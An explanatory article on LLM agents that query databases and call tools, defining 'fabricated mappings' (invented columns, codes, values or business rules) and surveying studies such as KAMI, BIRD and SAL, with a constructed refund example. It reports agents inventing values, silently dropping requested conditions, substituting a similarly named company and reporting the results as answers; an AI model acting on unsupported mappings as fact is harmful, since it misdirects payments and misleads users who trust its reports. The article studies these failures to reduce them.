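# Fabricated schema mappings and invented parameters in LLM agents that query databases and call tools

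## How an agent turns a request into a query or a tool call

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out tasks by searching databases and operating other software. People describe tasks in everyday words, but databases and software accept only certain names and values, so the agent has to translate. Sometimes it makes up a name or value, such as a column that does not exist or a customer code that nobody gave it, and carries on as though it were real. In some cases, the correct one is in the text it has just read. The result may be an error message, a wrong answer that looks right, or a payment to the wrong person.

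### Tables, columns and SQL

A relational database keeps its data in tables. *Concepts*, a page in the manual for the open-source database system PostgreSQL, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Every row has the same named columns, and each column holds values of one type, such as text, whole numbers or dates. The database's schema is the formal description of its tables, their columns and the columns' types.

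To get data out, people write queries in a language called SQL. PostgreSQL's *Querying a Table* uses a small table named `weather`, with the columns `city`, `temp_lo`, `temp_hi`, `prcp` and `date`. This query fetches San Francisco's rainy days:

```sql
SELECT * FROM weather
WHERE city = 'San Francisco' AND prcp > 0.0;
```

`SELECT` introduces the columns to return (the asterisk means all of them), `FROM` names the table, and `WHERE` sets a condition that rows must meet. One of the table's three rows meets it. Whoever wrote the query had to work out that `prcp` is short for precipitation and that "rainy" means a figure above zero. The database only compares its stored values with exactly what the query contains, so a search for the city `'SF'` would run without an error and return no rows.

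Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a query like this one. Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, give it a formal definition: for a question *q* and a schema *S*, the system looks for the query *Q* with the highest probability Pr(*Q* | *q*, *S*), and *Q* is correct if it runs and returns the answer that the question implies. In their example, the question "How many orders were placed in 2023?" becomes `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Orders WHERE year = 2023`. The word "orders" has turned into a table, and "in 2023" into a column and a value. Each of these is a mapping, meaning the agent's translation of a term in the request into a table, a column or a value or, when the agent operates some other piece of software, into the name of one of that software's inputs. ("How many" has turned into `COUNT(*)`, which is an operation on the data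 and belongs to the query's logic.)

That example is easy because the question and the schema use the same words. Often they don't, or one word could refer to several columns. Dave and colleagues point out that "name" might be an actor's or a director's, and that "last year" has to become a definite range of dates. Schema linking is the step that matches words in the question to tables and columns. *RAT-SQL* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2019) separates two kinds of clue for it. The question may contain all or part of a column's name, or it may contain a value that the column stores, as when the "4" in a question about cars points to the column for cylinders. Value clues are harder to use because finding them requires looking at the data.

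A system meant to work on any database cannot have learned every schema in advance, so it needs the schema as input along with the question, for instance as the `CREATE TABLE` statements that define the tables (*Extractive Schema Linking for Text-to-SQL*, 2025). Because a large database may contain a great many columns with similar names, *DexterSQL* (2026) uses schema linking to reduce the full schema to a "focused schema" before the model writes the final query. This can remove a column that the query needs, and the system has a further step that looks for missing columns and restores them.

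### Tool definitions

A tool is a piece of software that a model can ask to have run, such as a weather service, a refund system or a file reader. A developer describes the tool to the model in a tool definition. In *Define tools*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, a definition has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which lists the tool's arguments (its inputs), gives the type of each and marks which ones are required. The page's example, `get_weather`, has a required text argument, `location`, and an optional argument, `unit`, which must be either `celsius` or `fahrenheit`. Developers write these schemas in a notation called JSON Schema, whose reference section *Enumerated and constant values* calls a closed list of permitted values, such as the one for `unit`, an enum.

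A tool call is a short structured message with the tool's name and a value for each argument used, such as `get_weather` with `location` set to "New York". OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a strict mode that developers can turn on to make the message fit the tool's schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* warns that without this mode, the model might send the text `"2"` where the tool needs the number `2`, or leave out a required argument.

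An agent usually queries a database through a tool call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a published standard for connecting models to software, includes a sample tool named `execute_sql` with two required text arguments, `region` and `query`. The tool's schema accepts any text for `query`. The table and column names in that text must match the database's schema, and only the database can reject names that don't. A call can therefore satisfy the tool's schema while violating the database's.

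### The agent loop

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, boiled the idea down to one line: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." Anthropic's *How tool use works* spells the loop out:

1. The application sends the model the user's message together with the tool definitions.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls.
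3. The application runs them.
4. It sends the results back, along with the whole conversation so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model stops asking for tools, normally because it has written its final answer.

The model never runs anything, and it never receives the code behind a tool. Its information about a particular refund system or database comes from its context, which is all the text the application supplies: instructions, definitions, the user's words and earlier results. When a call fails, the application can add the error message to the context, and the model can try again. *SQL agent*, a tutorial for the LangChain software library for building agents, allows five attempts before the agent must give up and tell the user. If a call is wrong but raises no error, the model gets no error message to prompt another attempt.

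### Where documentation enters

Documentation is any text that explains what the names and values mean, including schema listings, tool descriptions, column notes and manuals. It can reach the agent in several ways.

The most direct way to tell a model which tools and tables exist is to print their definitions in the prompt. This is normally how models receive tool definitions. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes how the company's software inserts them into the system message, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. The definitions take up part of the limited text that the model can handle at once, which is a reason to keep them short, but detail helps the model use the tools well. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in tool performance and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. OpenAI proposes an "intern test", which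 is to check whether a person could use the function correctly given only the text the model gets. Developers can print a database schema in the prompt as well. One version of the LangChain tutorial includes every table definition under the heading "Authoritative schema (do not invent columns/tables)", which suggests that models had invented them before.

Developers can also have the agent look up the documentation with a tool. In LangChain's other version of the tutorial, the agent starts without the schema. It has to fetch the list of tables, pick the relevant ones, fetch their definitions and then write a query. This order depends on the model following the prompt. An earlier copy of the LangChain prompt tells the agent always to look at the tables first and adds "Do NOT skip this step", and a companion LangChain guide acknowledges that the prebuilt agent relied on the prompt for this.

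The explanation may also be in a manual among the data files. *DABstep* (2025), a set of 450 data analysis test tasks, gives agents tables of payments, a file of fees and a manual, `manual.md`, whose rules they must find and apply. An agent with a schema in its prompt has the relevant lines from the start, but one that relies on a lookup tool or a manual can act before it has read them.

### A constructed example

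The shop in this example is constructed, and so are its data. It has one table, `orders`:

| oid | d1 | d2 | amt | rgn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5001 | 2026-02-26 | 2026-03-02 | 18000 | 3 |
| 5002 | 2026-03-04 | 2026-03-06 | 42500 | 1 |
| 5003 | 2026-03-11 | 2026-03-13 | 9900 | 3 |
| 5004 | 2026-03-19 | 2026-03-23 | 31000 | 3 |
| 5005 | 2026-03-30 | 2026-04-02 | 56000 | 3 |
| 5006 | 2026-03-21 | 2026-03-24 | 27500 | 4 |

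The schema gives `d1` and `d2` as dates and the other columns as whole numbers. That is all it gives. A short manual explains the rest:

> `oid`: order number.
> `d1`: date the customer placed the order. `d2`: date the order shipped.
> `amt`: amount charged, in US cents.
> `rgn`: region of the delivery address. 1 = South, 2 = East, 3 = North, 4 = West.

The agent has a tool that runs SQL queries, a tool that opens the manual, and a refund tool with this definition:

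```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds one order in full.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_ref": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Order number (oid in the orders table)"
      },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "late", "duplicate"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["order_ref", "reason"]
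  }
}
```

A member of staff writes: "The most expensive order shipped to the North region in March 2026 arrived broken. Please refund it." The agent opens the manual, reads it and sends this query:

```sql
SELECT oid, amt FROM orders
WHERE rgn = 3
  AND d2 BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'
ORDER BY amt DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

The last two lines sort the matching orders from the highest amount down and keep the top one. Three orders match (5001, 5003 and 5004), and the database returns order 5004, at 31000 cents. The agent calls `issue_refund` with `order_ref` set to 5004 and `reason` set to `damaged`, receives a confirmation, and reports that it has refunded order 5004 for $310. Along the way it has made these mappings:

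| Words in the request | Mapping | Kind | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| "order" | `orders` | term to table | schema |
| "most expensive" | `amt` | term to column | manual |
| "shipped" | `d2` | term to column | manual |
| "region" | `rgn` | term to column | manual |
| "North" | 3 | term to value | manual |
| "March 2026" | 2026-03-01 to 2026-03-31 | term to value | the request itself |
| "it" | `order_ref` | term to argument | tool definition |
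| "it" | 5004 | term to value | query result |
| "arrived broken" | `reason` | term to argument | tool definition |
| "arrived broken" | `damaged` | term to value | enum in the tool definition |

A small difference in how the agent interprets the request can change who gets the money. If the agent had taken "shipped" to mean `d1`, order 5005 would have ranked first, even though it left the warehouse in April.

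### One invented value

Suppose the agent gets everything else right but writes `rgn = 1` for "North". This is a natural guess because people often list north first among the compass points. Nothing in the shop's materials supports it, and in the manual 1 stands for South. The query still runs because the column exists and 1 is a whole number. The table has a row with that value, so the query returns order 5002, at 42500 cents. The refund call is also valid because 5002 is a real order number and `damaged` is on the list. The agent reports a $425 refund for the North region's most expensive March order, but the money has gone to a customer in the South for an order nobody complained about. The customer with the broken goods has received nothing.

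The link from "North" to 1 is a fabricated mapping, which means that the agent acts on it as if it were established, although nothing in the schema, the documentation, the data or the conversation supports it. If the agent had mapped every term correctly but sorted the amounts in the wrong direction, it would have made a reasoning mistake instead.

The definition depends on whether a mapping is supported, which is different from whether it is true. If the manual were out of date and still listed 1 as North, an agent that followed it would refund the wrong order without having fabricated anything. An agent that never opened the manual and happened to guess 3 would have made a supported mapping by luck, with no better grounds than the agent that guessed 1. The definition also requires the agent to act on the mapping as fact. An agent that asks the member of staff whether region 1 is the North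 has made the same guess but has not yet treated it as fact, and one reply is enough to correct it before any money is refunded.

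## How a fabricated mapping differs from a reasoning mistake

An agent that writes `rgn = 1` for "North" and an agent that sorts the amounts in the wrong direction can both refund the wrong customer, but the two errors need different fixes. Better documentation might prevent the agent from choosing the wrong region code, but it wouldn't correct the sort order.

Several research teams have measured the share of failures that begin with the wrong data, and their figures range from about a tenth to nearly two thirds. Much of that variation comes from how each team distinguishes these failures from reasoning mistakes.

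### Five kinds of error

The right answer to the request in the constructed example, for the most expensive order shipped to the North in March 2026, is order 5004. The agent can miss it in at least five ways:

| Case | What the agent writes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A name that does not exist | `region = 3` | The database reports an error |
| A real column given a meaning it lacks | `d1` for the shipping date | Refund of order 5005 |
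| An invented stored value | `rgn = 1` for "North" | Refund of order 5002 |
| An invented business rule | `AND amt <= 30000`, for a $300 refund limit that nobody set | Refund of order 5001 |
| Correct mappings with faulty logic | `ORDER BY amt ASC` | Refund of order 5003 |

Only the faulty sort is a pure reasoning mistake. The other four are fabricated mappings.

A business rule fits the definition of a mapping less neatly than a column or a value does, because it may be a whole condition or formula, but the agent still has to find it out and cannot work it out. For example, an agent could not deduce from a column's name that a company's data team had decided to leave cancelled orders out of "revenue", or to use "region" for the customer's region and not the store's. Both examples come from *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026).

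A name that doesn't exist is the easiest case to notice because the database usually rejects it, but not always. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, describe a query that used a column called `disp_id` in a table of bank clients that has no such column. SQLite used a `disp_id` column from another table in the query instead, which made the condition true for every row. The fact that a query runs is also weak evidence that it is correct. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, checked whether the queries that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote for 800 questions ran and returned rows. This check was no better than chance at separating the right queries from the wrong ones.

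### Two tests

Two tests help distinguish a fabricated mapping from a reasoning mistake. The replacement test consists of replacing the suspect mapping with the right one, changing nothing else, and checking whether the rest of the work is correct. The lookup test consists of checking whether looking something up, with no further thought, would have prevented the error.

Changing `rgn = 1` to `rgn = 3` makes the query return order 5004, and the refund goes to the right person. The manual says that 3 is the North, so the agent only had to copy it. Both tests therefore point to a fabricated mapping, even if the agent was given that line and wrote 1 anyway. The faulty sort has no wrong mapping to replace, and the shop's manual doesn't cover sorting, so both tests point to a reasoning mistake.

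The tests can disagree when an agent picks a real column through a bad inference. Suppose the manual described `d1` and `d2` as the dates on which an order was placed and shipped, without identifying which is which. An agent could still work it out, because `d1` is the earlier date in every row and a shop can't ship an order before the customer places it. Suppose the agent sees that `d1` is always earlier but concludes that it must be the shipping date. By the replacement test, the fault is in the mapping, because replacing `d1` with `d2` is enough to correct the query. By the lookup test, it is a reasoning mistake, because the agent had already looked at all the available information and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

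In such a case it seems best to keep both labels, because the choice of `d1` is a fabricated mapping produced by a reasoning mistake. The replacement test shows where the error is, and the lookup test shows what was missing. Either a clearer manual or a better reasoner would have prevented the error.

Real cases can be even less clear. *GRIPS* (Mitra, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about high schools "in Monterey". The system searched for Monterey among the cities, while the reference query, which the test's makers treat as correct, searched among the counties. Changing the column fixes the filter. But Monterey is both a city and a county in California, and you can't tell from a list of columns which one the person meant.

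*Rethinking Schema Linking* (2025) came close to running the replacement test on a large scale, using BIRD, a public benchmark of questions about real databases. Four models each wrote queries twice, once with the full schema and once with only the tables and columns that appear in the reference query. The shorter schema raised accuracy by 8.6 to 11.3 percentage points, but the models still got between 36% and 52% of the questions wrong. The models are old, and the experiment corrected neither values nor business rules. Still, the result suggests that picking the right tables and columns left much of the problem unsolved.

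Giving a model the correct mapping can also give away part of the reasoning. *IndicDBBench* (2026), which tests text-to-SQL in Indian languages, includes a condition in which the model receives the correct values to search for. The paper points out that supplying "Assam" also tells the model that the query needs a filter on Assam. Any improvement from supplying the correct values is therefore an upper limit on what better value lookup could achieve.

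For the lookup test, Rumiantsau and Fokeev gave three models 100 questions about a retail database, first with only the schema, then with the schema and a four-kilobyte document explaining the business terms and conventions. Accuracy rose by 17 to 23 percentage points, to about 68% for each model. Both authors work for Cube, which sells software for managing such definitions, so they have an interest in the result, though they have published their code and data. Documents of this kind usually also contain formulas, such as how to calculate gross margin, so some of what the models looked up may have been reasoning that a person had already done.

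### How researchers have sorted the errors

An early attempt to divide these errors came from Qu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Before Generation, Align it!*, at a time when GPT-4 was among the strongest models available. They called the errors hallucinations and split them into schema-based and logic-based ones:

| Category | Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema-based | Schema contradiction | Looks for `language` in a table that lacks it | 30% |
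| Schema-based | Attribute overanalysis | Asked for the tallest player, returns the height as well as the name | 49% |
| Schema-based | Value misrepresentation | Writes `'M'` where the database stores `'Male'` | 24% |
| Logic-based | Join redundancy | Brings in a table that the query doesn't need | 15% |
| Logic-based | Clause abuse | Adds a needless `GROUP BY`, which groups rows together | 25% |
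| Logic-based | Mathematical delusion | Calls an imaginary function, `DIVIDE` | 17% |

The shares add up to 160%, so the types evidently overlap. The schema-based and logic-based categories don't match the distinction between fabricated mappings and reasoning mistakes. The most common schema-based type is returning an extra column. The player's height is a real column, and it was interpreted correctly; the mistake was about what the person wanted to see. The logic-based example uses `DIVIDE`, a function that doesn't exist in SQLite, and checking a list of SQLite's functions would have revealed the error. Qu and colleagues also note that a hallucination in their sense need not lead to a wrong answer, since a query with an unnecessary table can still return the right rows.

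Shen and colleagues spent about 840 person-hours sorting 4,602 wrong queries into 27 types. The queries came from four text-to-SQL systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, tested on BIRD and on Spider, a benchmark with simpler questions. The researchers also set aside 1,905 queries because the benchmark's grading of them was unreliable. In about half of those, the reference query was wrong.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite this study for the claim that schema-linking and business-logic errors account for over 80% of execution failures, but the original finding is narrower. An execution failure is a query that the database cannot run. Shen and colleagues traced 81.2% of these failures to schema errors, such as names that matched nothing in the database, and the rest to syntax errors. Business-logic errors are not included because a query that breaks a business rule still runs.

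Schema errors also made up only 197 (7.5%) of the 2,620 errors counted on BIRD. Just 33 of them (1.3% of all errors) involved a plausible table or column name that did not exist. The most common of the other schema errors was looking for a real column in the wrong table. Searching a column for a value it could not contain was much more common than inventing a name, at 233 errors (8.9%).

The study's figures don't give a total for fabricated mappings. Another 36.1% of the BIRD errors were what the study calls semantic errors, which include both choosing the wrong table and sorting in the wrong order. A further 35% could not be classified because the query needed a complete rewrite. The study does show that invented names, the most recognisable kind of fabrication, were rare in systems that put the schema in the prompt.

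Mitra and colleagues asked where each failure began. They ran a text-to-SQL system with a fixed prompt on BIRD and on TempTabQA-C, a set of questions about athletes' careers, and examined every failure. Each received one label, for the point at which the error first appeared:

| Where the error first appeared | TempTabQA-C (484 failures) | BIRD (153 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Before computation ("grounding"): wrong field, value, filter or link between tables | 53.9% | 64.7% |
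| During computation ("operator"): wrong calculation, comparison, ranking or time condition | 43.2% | 32.0% |
| At execution: no usable query or answer | 2.9% | 3.3% |

On both benchmarks, most failures began before the system had computed anything. However, the grounding category covers more than fabrication, including taking an unnecessary route between two tables and failing to see that a question calls for several answers. It also excludes some fabrications. A query that used a non-existent column, `tournament_id`, counts as an execution error because the database could not run it. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that picking one main cause for a failure with several stages can be subjective.

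They also tested a remedy in which fixed rules matched the question's words to the data and gave the model a list of the matches before it wrote its query. With nothing else changed, the best version of this list raised accuracy on TempTabQA-C by 3.85 points for GPT-5-nano and 2.80 for Llama 3.3 70B. The effect on BIRD was smaller. These gains are modest if over half of the failures come from grounding, but the rules can miss matches or get them wrong, so a perfect list might have done more.

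### Evidence that agents usually find the right data

Newer agents on harder tasks have produced nearly the opposite result. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Data Agent Benchmark, 104 questions that each require data from more than one database. The same book's identifier may be written differently in two databases, and a publication date may be inside a paragraph of text. The best of the three agents in the main test ran on GPT-5.5 and got 57% right on average.

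Ma and colleagues defined failure types after reading 30 failed attempts, then had GPT-5 use them to classify 196 attempts that ended in a wrong answer. GPT-5 attributed 57% to faulty implementation, 31% to a wrong plan and only 11% to selecting the wrong data.

The labels are rough. One author checked 30 of them, and 20 matched exactly. When GPT-5.4 labelled the same attempts, it moved many from implementation to planning, leaving 44% in implementation and 42% in planning. But it labelled 13% as wrong data selection, so that share stayed low whichever model did the labelling.

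Some fabricated mappings could be counted under the other labels. The instructions to GPT-5 list "Adding constraints not requested by the user" as an example of a wrong plan, and an invented refund limit would fit that description. The label for wrong data selection also applies only if the plan was otherwise right. In one case of faulty implementation, an agent looking for a book's publication year searched the right column for any four digits beginning with 19 or 20, which could pick out 1932 from the book's ISBN when the real year was 2004. By the replacement test, the fault there is in a value.

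Relabelling can't explain the whole result, though. None of the agents in the main test answered any question about patents, because the dates were worded in many different ways and the search patterns the agents wrote could not catch them all. The agents knew where the dates were but lacked a good enough method of extracting them.

*DataSpace* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its 410 tasks require an agent to find data in a collection of files, documents and videos. Grok 4.5, the most accurate of six models, got about two thirds right, and the researchers traced the causes of 136 of its failures. Three came from choosing the wrong source, and 21 from errors in extracting values or matching them to the question. In 71 cases the agent made its mistake while producing the final answer. In 60 of those, it already had the result it needed but then added or left out columns.

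*OfficePrism* (2026) found more trouble with the data itself. Kimi K3, in the best-performing set-up, failed 101 of 420 office tasks. Nearly three quarters of the causes of failure found in its answers were wrong values or records, extra items, or missing items. Typically it had chosen the wrong one of two similarly named records, or searched with a slightly wrong filter. A model can choose the wrong one of two real records through carelessness, without inventing anything, so these figures don't measure fabrication either.

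### Why the shares differ

Part of the disagreement is over terminology. Qu and colleagues class returning an extra column as a schema-based error, and it is their largest such type, while *DataSpace* treats it as a fault in writing out the answer. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classes both missing and overlooked information as reasoning failures, so even `rgn = 1` would count as one. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) has a category for database agents that assume a familiar schema pattern holds without checking. That category is close to fabricated mapping, but the paper groups errors by cause rather than by where they appear.

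Allowing only one label per failure also affects how failures are classified. Suppose the agent writes `rgn = 1` and also sorts in the wrong direction. Only one March order went to the South, so the query returns order 5002 whichever way it sorts. Correcting the region reveals the sorting mistake, because the query then returns order 5003, the cheapest in the North. A labeller who records the earliest error would count this failure as a mapping error, while one who blames the data only when the plan is sound would count it as a planning error.

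The share of failures of each type also depends on what the agent could read. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote queries for an Oracle database without seeing the schema, and 488 of 500 failed. The paper attributes this to the missing column names, not the model's reasoning. A query that fails on a column name returns no result that could be used to judge its logic, so nearly every failure in such a test will look like a mapping error.

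Giving an agent the information it lacks can raise the share of its failures that are reasoning mistakes. If 60 of 100 failures are fabricated mappings and 40 are reasoning mistakes, a manual that prevents 50 of the fabrications raises the share of reasoning mistakes from 40% to 80%, although the agent reasons no worse than before. *MEM-SQL* (2026) reports a similar shift for a system that draws on a memory of earlier queries. On BEAVER, a benchmark based on company data warehouses, errors in choosing tables made up 33.7% of the system's wrong answers, compared with 55.0% for the strongest competing memory system. Errors in totals, counts and other aggregations persisted.

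Agents in the Data Agent Benchmark rarely chose the wrong data. They received descriptions of every database and hints about how the researchers had scrambled the data, which may have helped, but accuracy fell by only 2 to 5 points when Ma and colleagues removed both. The agents then made three to nine more tool calls per attempt and found much of the missing information themselves. The researchers labelled failures only from the fully informed attempts, so it is unknown whether agents chose the wrong data more often without the descriptions.

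Finally, a stronger model changes the relative frequency of these errors. Shen and colleagues ran the MAC-SQL system on BIRD with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. With GPT-4o, wrong table choices fell from 87 to 10, and searches for values that a column could not contain fell from 59 to 26. A purely logical error, treating a list of results as a single value, rose from 15 to 22.

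## Invented tables and columns in database tasks

An agent working on an unfamiliar database can look up the table and column names before writing a query, or guess the names and see whether the query runs. Some models guess even when a single tool call would list them.

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) gives the most detailed account of this behaviour. JV Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, the company that built the study's benchmark, read 900 traces by hand. A trace is the full record of one attempt at a task, with the model's messages, its tool calls and their results.

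### The KAMI traces

The benchmark is the Kamiwaza Agentic Merit Index (KAMI), a set of routine office tasks with files, spreadsheets and databases. It randomises the names and figures in every trial, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. Roig chose IBM's Granite 4 Small, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, all from 2025. All three ran without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. For each model, Roig drew 30 random trials from each of ten scenarios.

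An agent had up to 20 turns, with one tool call per turn. Its prompt described 29 tools, including one that lists a database's tables and one that returns the complete schema. The prompt did not include the schema.

Three of the scenarios use SQL databases. The scores are correct answers out of 30:

| Task | Tables | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order count: orders above a given amount from one region | 4, of which 2 needed | 13 | 28 | 30 |
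| Business report: six separate figures | the same 4 | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| Revenue: sales of one product category in one region | 6, of which 3 needed | 19 | 19 | 20 |

The names in the order-count database are readable but differ slightly from the obvious ones. Orders are in `enterprise_orders`, order amounts are in `ORD_AMT`, and customer regions are in `LOC_CD`.

Granite's successful attempts at the order count typically went like this:

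1. It queries a table called `orders` and gets an error, because no such table exists.
2. It lists the tables and finds `enterprise_orders`.
3. It sends a new query with the right table and a guessed column name, and gets another error.
4. It fetches the schema, reads the column names and writes a correct query.

Between steps 2 and 3, Granite guessed the columns even though an error had just shown that its guess about the table was wrong. It looked up only what the last error required.

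In some of the 17 failed trials, the agent never got past step 3 and kept trying column names without opening the schema. In others, it dropped the condition it could not express and counted the large orders from every region. That query runs without an error but does not answer the question in the task. Roig does not say how many trials followed each pattern.

Maverick often started the same way, guessing names such as `orders`, `region` and `order_total`, but it usually used the schema tools after an error and finished with 28 correct answers. DeepSeek read the schema before querying and got all 30 right.

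These recoveries depended on the database rejecting the invented names. In one of KAMI's spreadsheet tasks, Maverick had to write Python code to find the average age of a company's customers, and it guessed that the column was called `age` when it was called `AGE_YRS`. The code checked whether a column existed before using it, so the wrong name caused no error and the average came out as 0.0. Customers cannot have an average age of zero, so the output showed that something was wrong, but a plausible wrong average would not have. Maverick recovered from a mistake of some kind in 21 of its 22 successful trials, typically by reading back its output, noticing the impossible average, and checking the column headings.

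### Real columns with guessed meanings

Reading the schema did not end the guessing. It moved to what the columns meant and what values they held.

When asked how many orders "above 24734" came from a region, Granite and Maverick sometimes filtered on the order number (`ORD_ID`) instead of the order amount (`ORD_AMT`). This mistake caused both of Maverick's failures on the order count. The table holds at most 1,000 orders with automatically assigned numbers, so such a filter probably gives a count of zero. Roig guesses that training data seldom uses figures this uneven as thresholds for money, and that a human reader would not be confused. The wording may have contributed, since the request doesn't mention a currency or use the word "worth".

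Granite also invented region codes. In the business report it sometimes searched `LOC_CD` for `SW`, got zero and reported zero without checking. The column stored the region exactly as the request spelled it, so copying the word would have worked. The column's name, which looks like "location code", may well have suggested an abbreviation. Guessed values were also the main cause of Maverick's 17 failures on the report.

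DeepSeek was more careful, though not consistently. In 27 of its 30 order-count trials, it listed the distinct values in `LOC_CD` before filtering on them. On the longer business report, it sometimes checked the status codes after getting a zero but accepted a zero from the region column without checking that column's values. Because KAMI randomises its data, zero is sometimes the right answer, and an agent has to check the stored values to know whether it is.

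The business report also asks about a company that may be missing from the database, in which case the correct figures are zero. DeepSeek and Maverick sometimes found that the company was missing but reported the figures for one with a similar name instead. DeepSeek sometimes removed the company filter, so the figures covered every company.

On the revenue task, all ten of DeepSeek's failures came from multiplying `BASE_PRICE` by `ORDER_AMT`, although `ORDER_AMT` was already the money received. The other two models made the same mistake. `BASE_PRICE` is an unneeded column in the products table, which the correct query needs for the product category. Roig nevertheless attributes the mistake to distractor tables, meaning tables that the task does not need, and compares it to Chekhov's gun because the model treats anything in view as having a use.

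A simpler explanation is that the agent read "amount" as a number of units, since the orders table in this task has no quantity column. Multiplying by the price would then be right. But in a related KAMI task, order amounts run from about 15,000 to 75,000, which would be unusually large numbers of units for ordinary orders. An agent that looked at a few rows would have had good reason to doubt its reading of the column.

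Granite failed the revenue task in another way in 4 of its 11 wrong trials. It fetched the schema, which included the tables it needed, and then abandoned the task. In one trace, the reason it gave was that the "required" table `order_items` was missing. Many shop databases have a table with that name, but this one did not, and the task did not require it.

### What an instruction changed

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent to use the schema tool, which was always available. Roig had already tried this in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), which ran KAMI on 35 model configurations. To design an easier version of the order count, Roig watched two models fail at the original. They guessed the schema without calling the schema tool and made assumptions about the values in one column. The easier version therefore told the agent to begin with the schema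 tool and gave that column a more obvious name.

The average score across all models rose from 19.56 to 29.25 out of 30. One of the weakest, Qwen3 4B without reasoning, went from about 1 to 26. Granite, which Roig tested later, went from 13 to 30.

Granite could evidently read a schema and write the query, because it did both in its 13 successful trials, but it lacked the habit of checking the schema before acting. It had not yet seen the schema when it made its first guess, so these guesses did not override anything it had read.

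It is less certain how much of the gain came from the instruction. The later study credits the instruction alone, but the task also had a renamed column, and Roig did not test the two changes separately. Other scores in the earlier paper suggest that names matter a good deal. Qwen3 14B without reasoning averaged about 6 out of 30 on the original order count, but scored 30 out of 30 in all eight runs of the revenue task, even though that task needs three tables instead of two. The revenue database uses plain names such as `orders`, `customers` and `REGION`, which a model is likely to guess correctly. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that some agents succeed because the database happens to match their guesses.

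For the business report, Roig made the same changes and added a rule that the answer is zero if the requested company is not in the database. DeepSeek's accuracy over 240 trials rose from 52.9% to 87.5%. Schema guessing disappeared, and nearly all mistakes over missing companies did too. Most of the remaining failures involved a missing order status, which the rule did not mention. DeepSeek apparently did not extend the rule to that case.

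Part of DeepSeek's gain came from new information in the rule. The original task included no instruction to report zero for an absent company, so without the rule the agent could only guess what to report. Substituting another company was still a fabrication, because no reading of the request supports it.

The fuller hint was also much less effective for other models. The average across all configurations in the earlier paper rose only from 5.84 to 7.33 out of 30, and Maverick's fell from 14.5 to 13. Qwen3 235B Instruct, the best model in that test, did worse with the fuller hint in all three sets of runs. In one set, its accuracy dropped from 71.7% to 56.2%.

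Roig traced much of Qwen's decline to errors in capitalizing values. Without the hint, the model tended to copy values such as "active" from the request, which was correct. With the hint, it more often wrote `Active`, as if following a database convention. The model sampled the stored values in 15 of 480 trials without the hint and in none of the 480 with it, a difference too small to account for most of the decline. An instruction to read the schema can fix invented names but leave invented values, because a schema lists columns without showing their contents.

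### Names produced without a schema

A KAMI agent could have looked up the names it guessed. In the Oracle experiment in *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, where 488 of 500 queries failed to run, GPT-4o-mini had no schema and no way of getting one. The database was TPC-H, a standard test database about a supply chain, with eight tables. The researchers examined 50 of the failures by hand:

| Error | Failures |
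|---|---|
| A table or column that does not exist | 41 |
| A real column attributed to the wrong table | 7 |
| Syntax from another database system | 2 |

One invented table was `ORDERS_SUMMARY`; the real table is `ORDERS`. Many column guesses can be nearly right and still fail, because TPC-H puts a table prefix on every column. The order date is `O_ORDERDATE`, for example, so Oracle rejects `ORDERDATE`.

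This experiment measures the model's priors, the names and structures it tends to produce from training when it is shown no schema. It doesn't test whether the model disregards documentation, because the model was given none. It is also a weak test of the model's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini had probably seen TPC-H's column names in training, because TPC-H is so widely used, but a question about orders gave it no reason to think that this database was TPC-H.

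The researchers then supplied the schema in several ways:

| What the model received | Queries that ran | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 12 | 11 |
| A handwritten description of the schema | 475 | 310 |
| SAL, first version | 475 | 292 |
| SAL, second version | 487 | 313 |

SAL is a program that reads the current table and column names from Oracle's catalogue and puts those that seem relevant into the prompt. The first version chose tables by keyword matching and sometimes left out one that the query needed. The second adds related tables and includes the full schema when a question looks complicated. SAL also checks each query's column references against the catalogue before the query runs. It corrects predictable errors, such as a missing prefix, and returns other incorrect names to the model with a list of the real ones.

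Almost all of the improvement came from showing the model the names. The second version of SAL got three more questions right than the handwritten description, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its checks recovered 37 correct answers, 22 by automatic correction and 15 by a retry. Without the checks, it would have had 276 correct answers, against 310 for the handwritten description. This suggests that selecting tables reduced accuracy and the checks made up for it. The main advantage of SAL is that nobody has to write and update the description.

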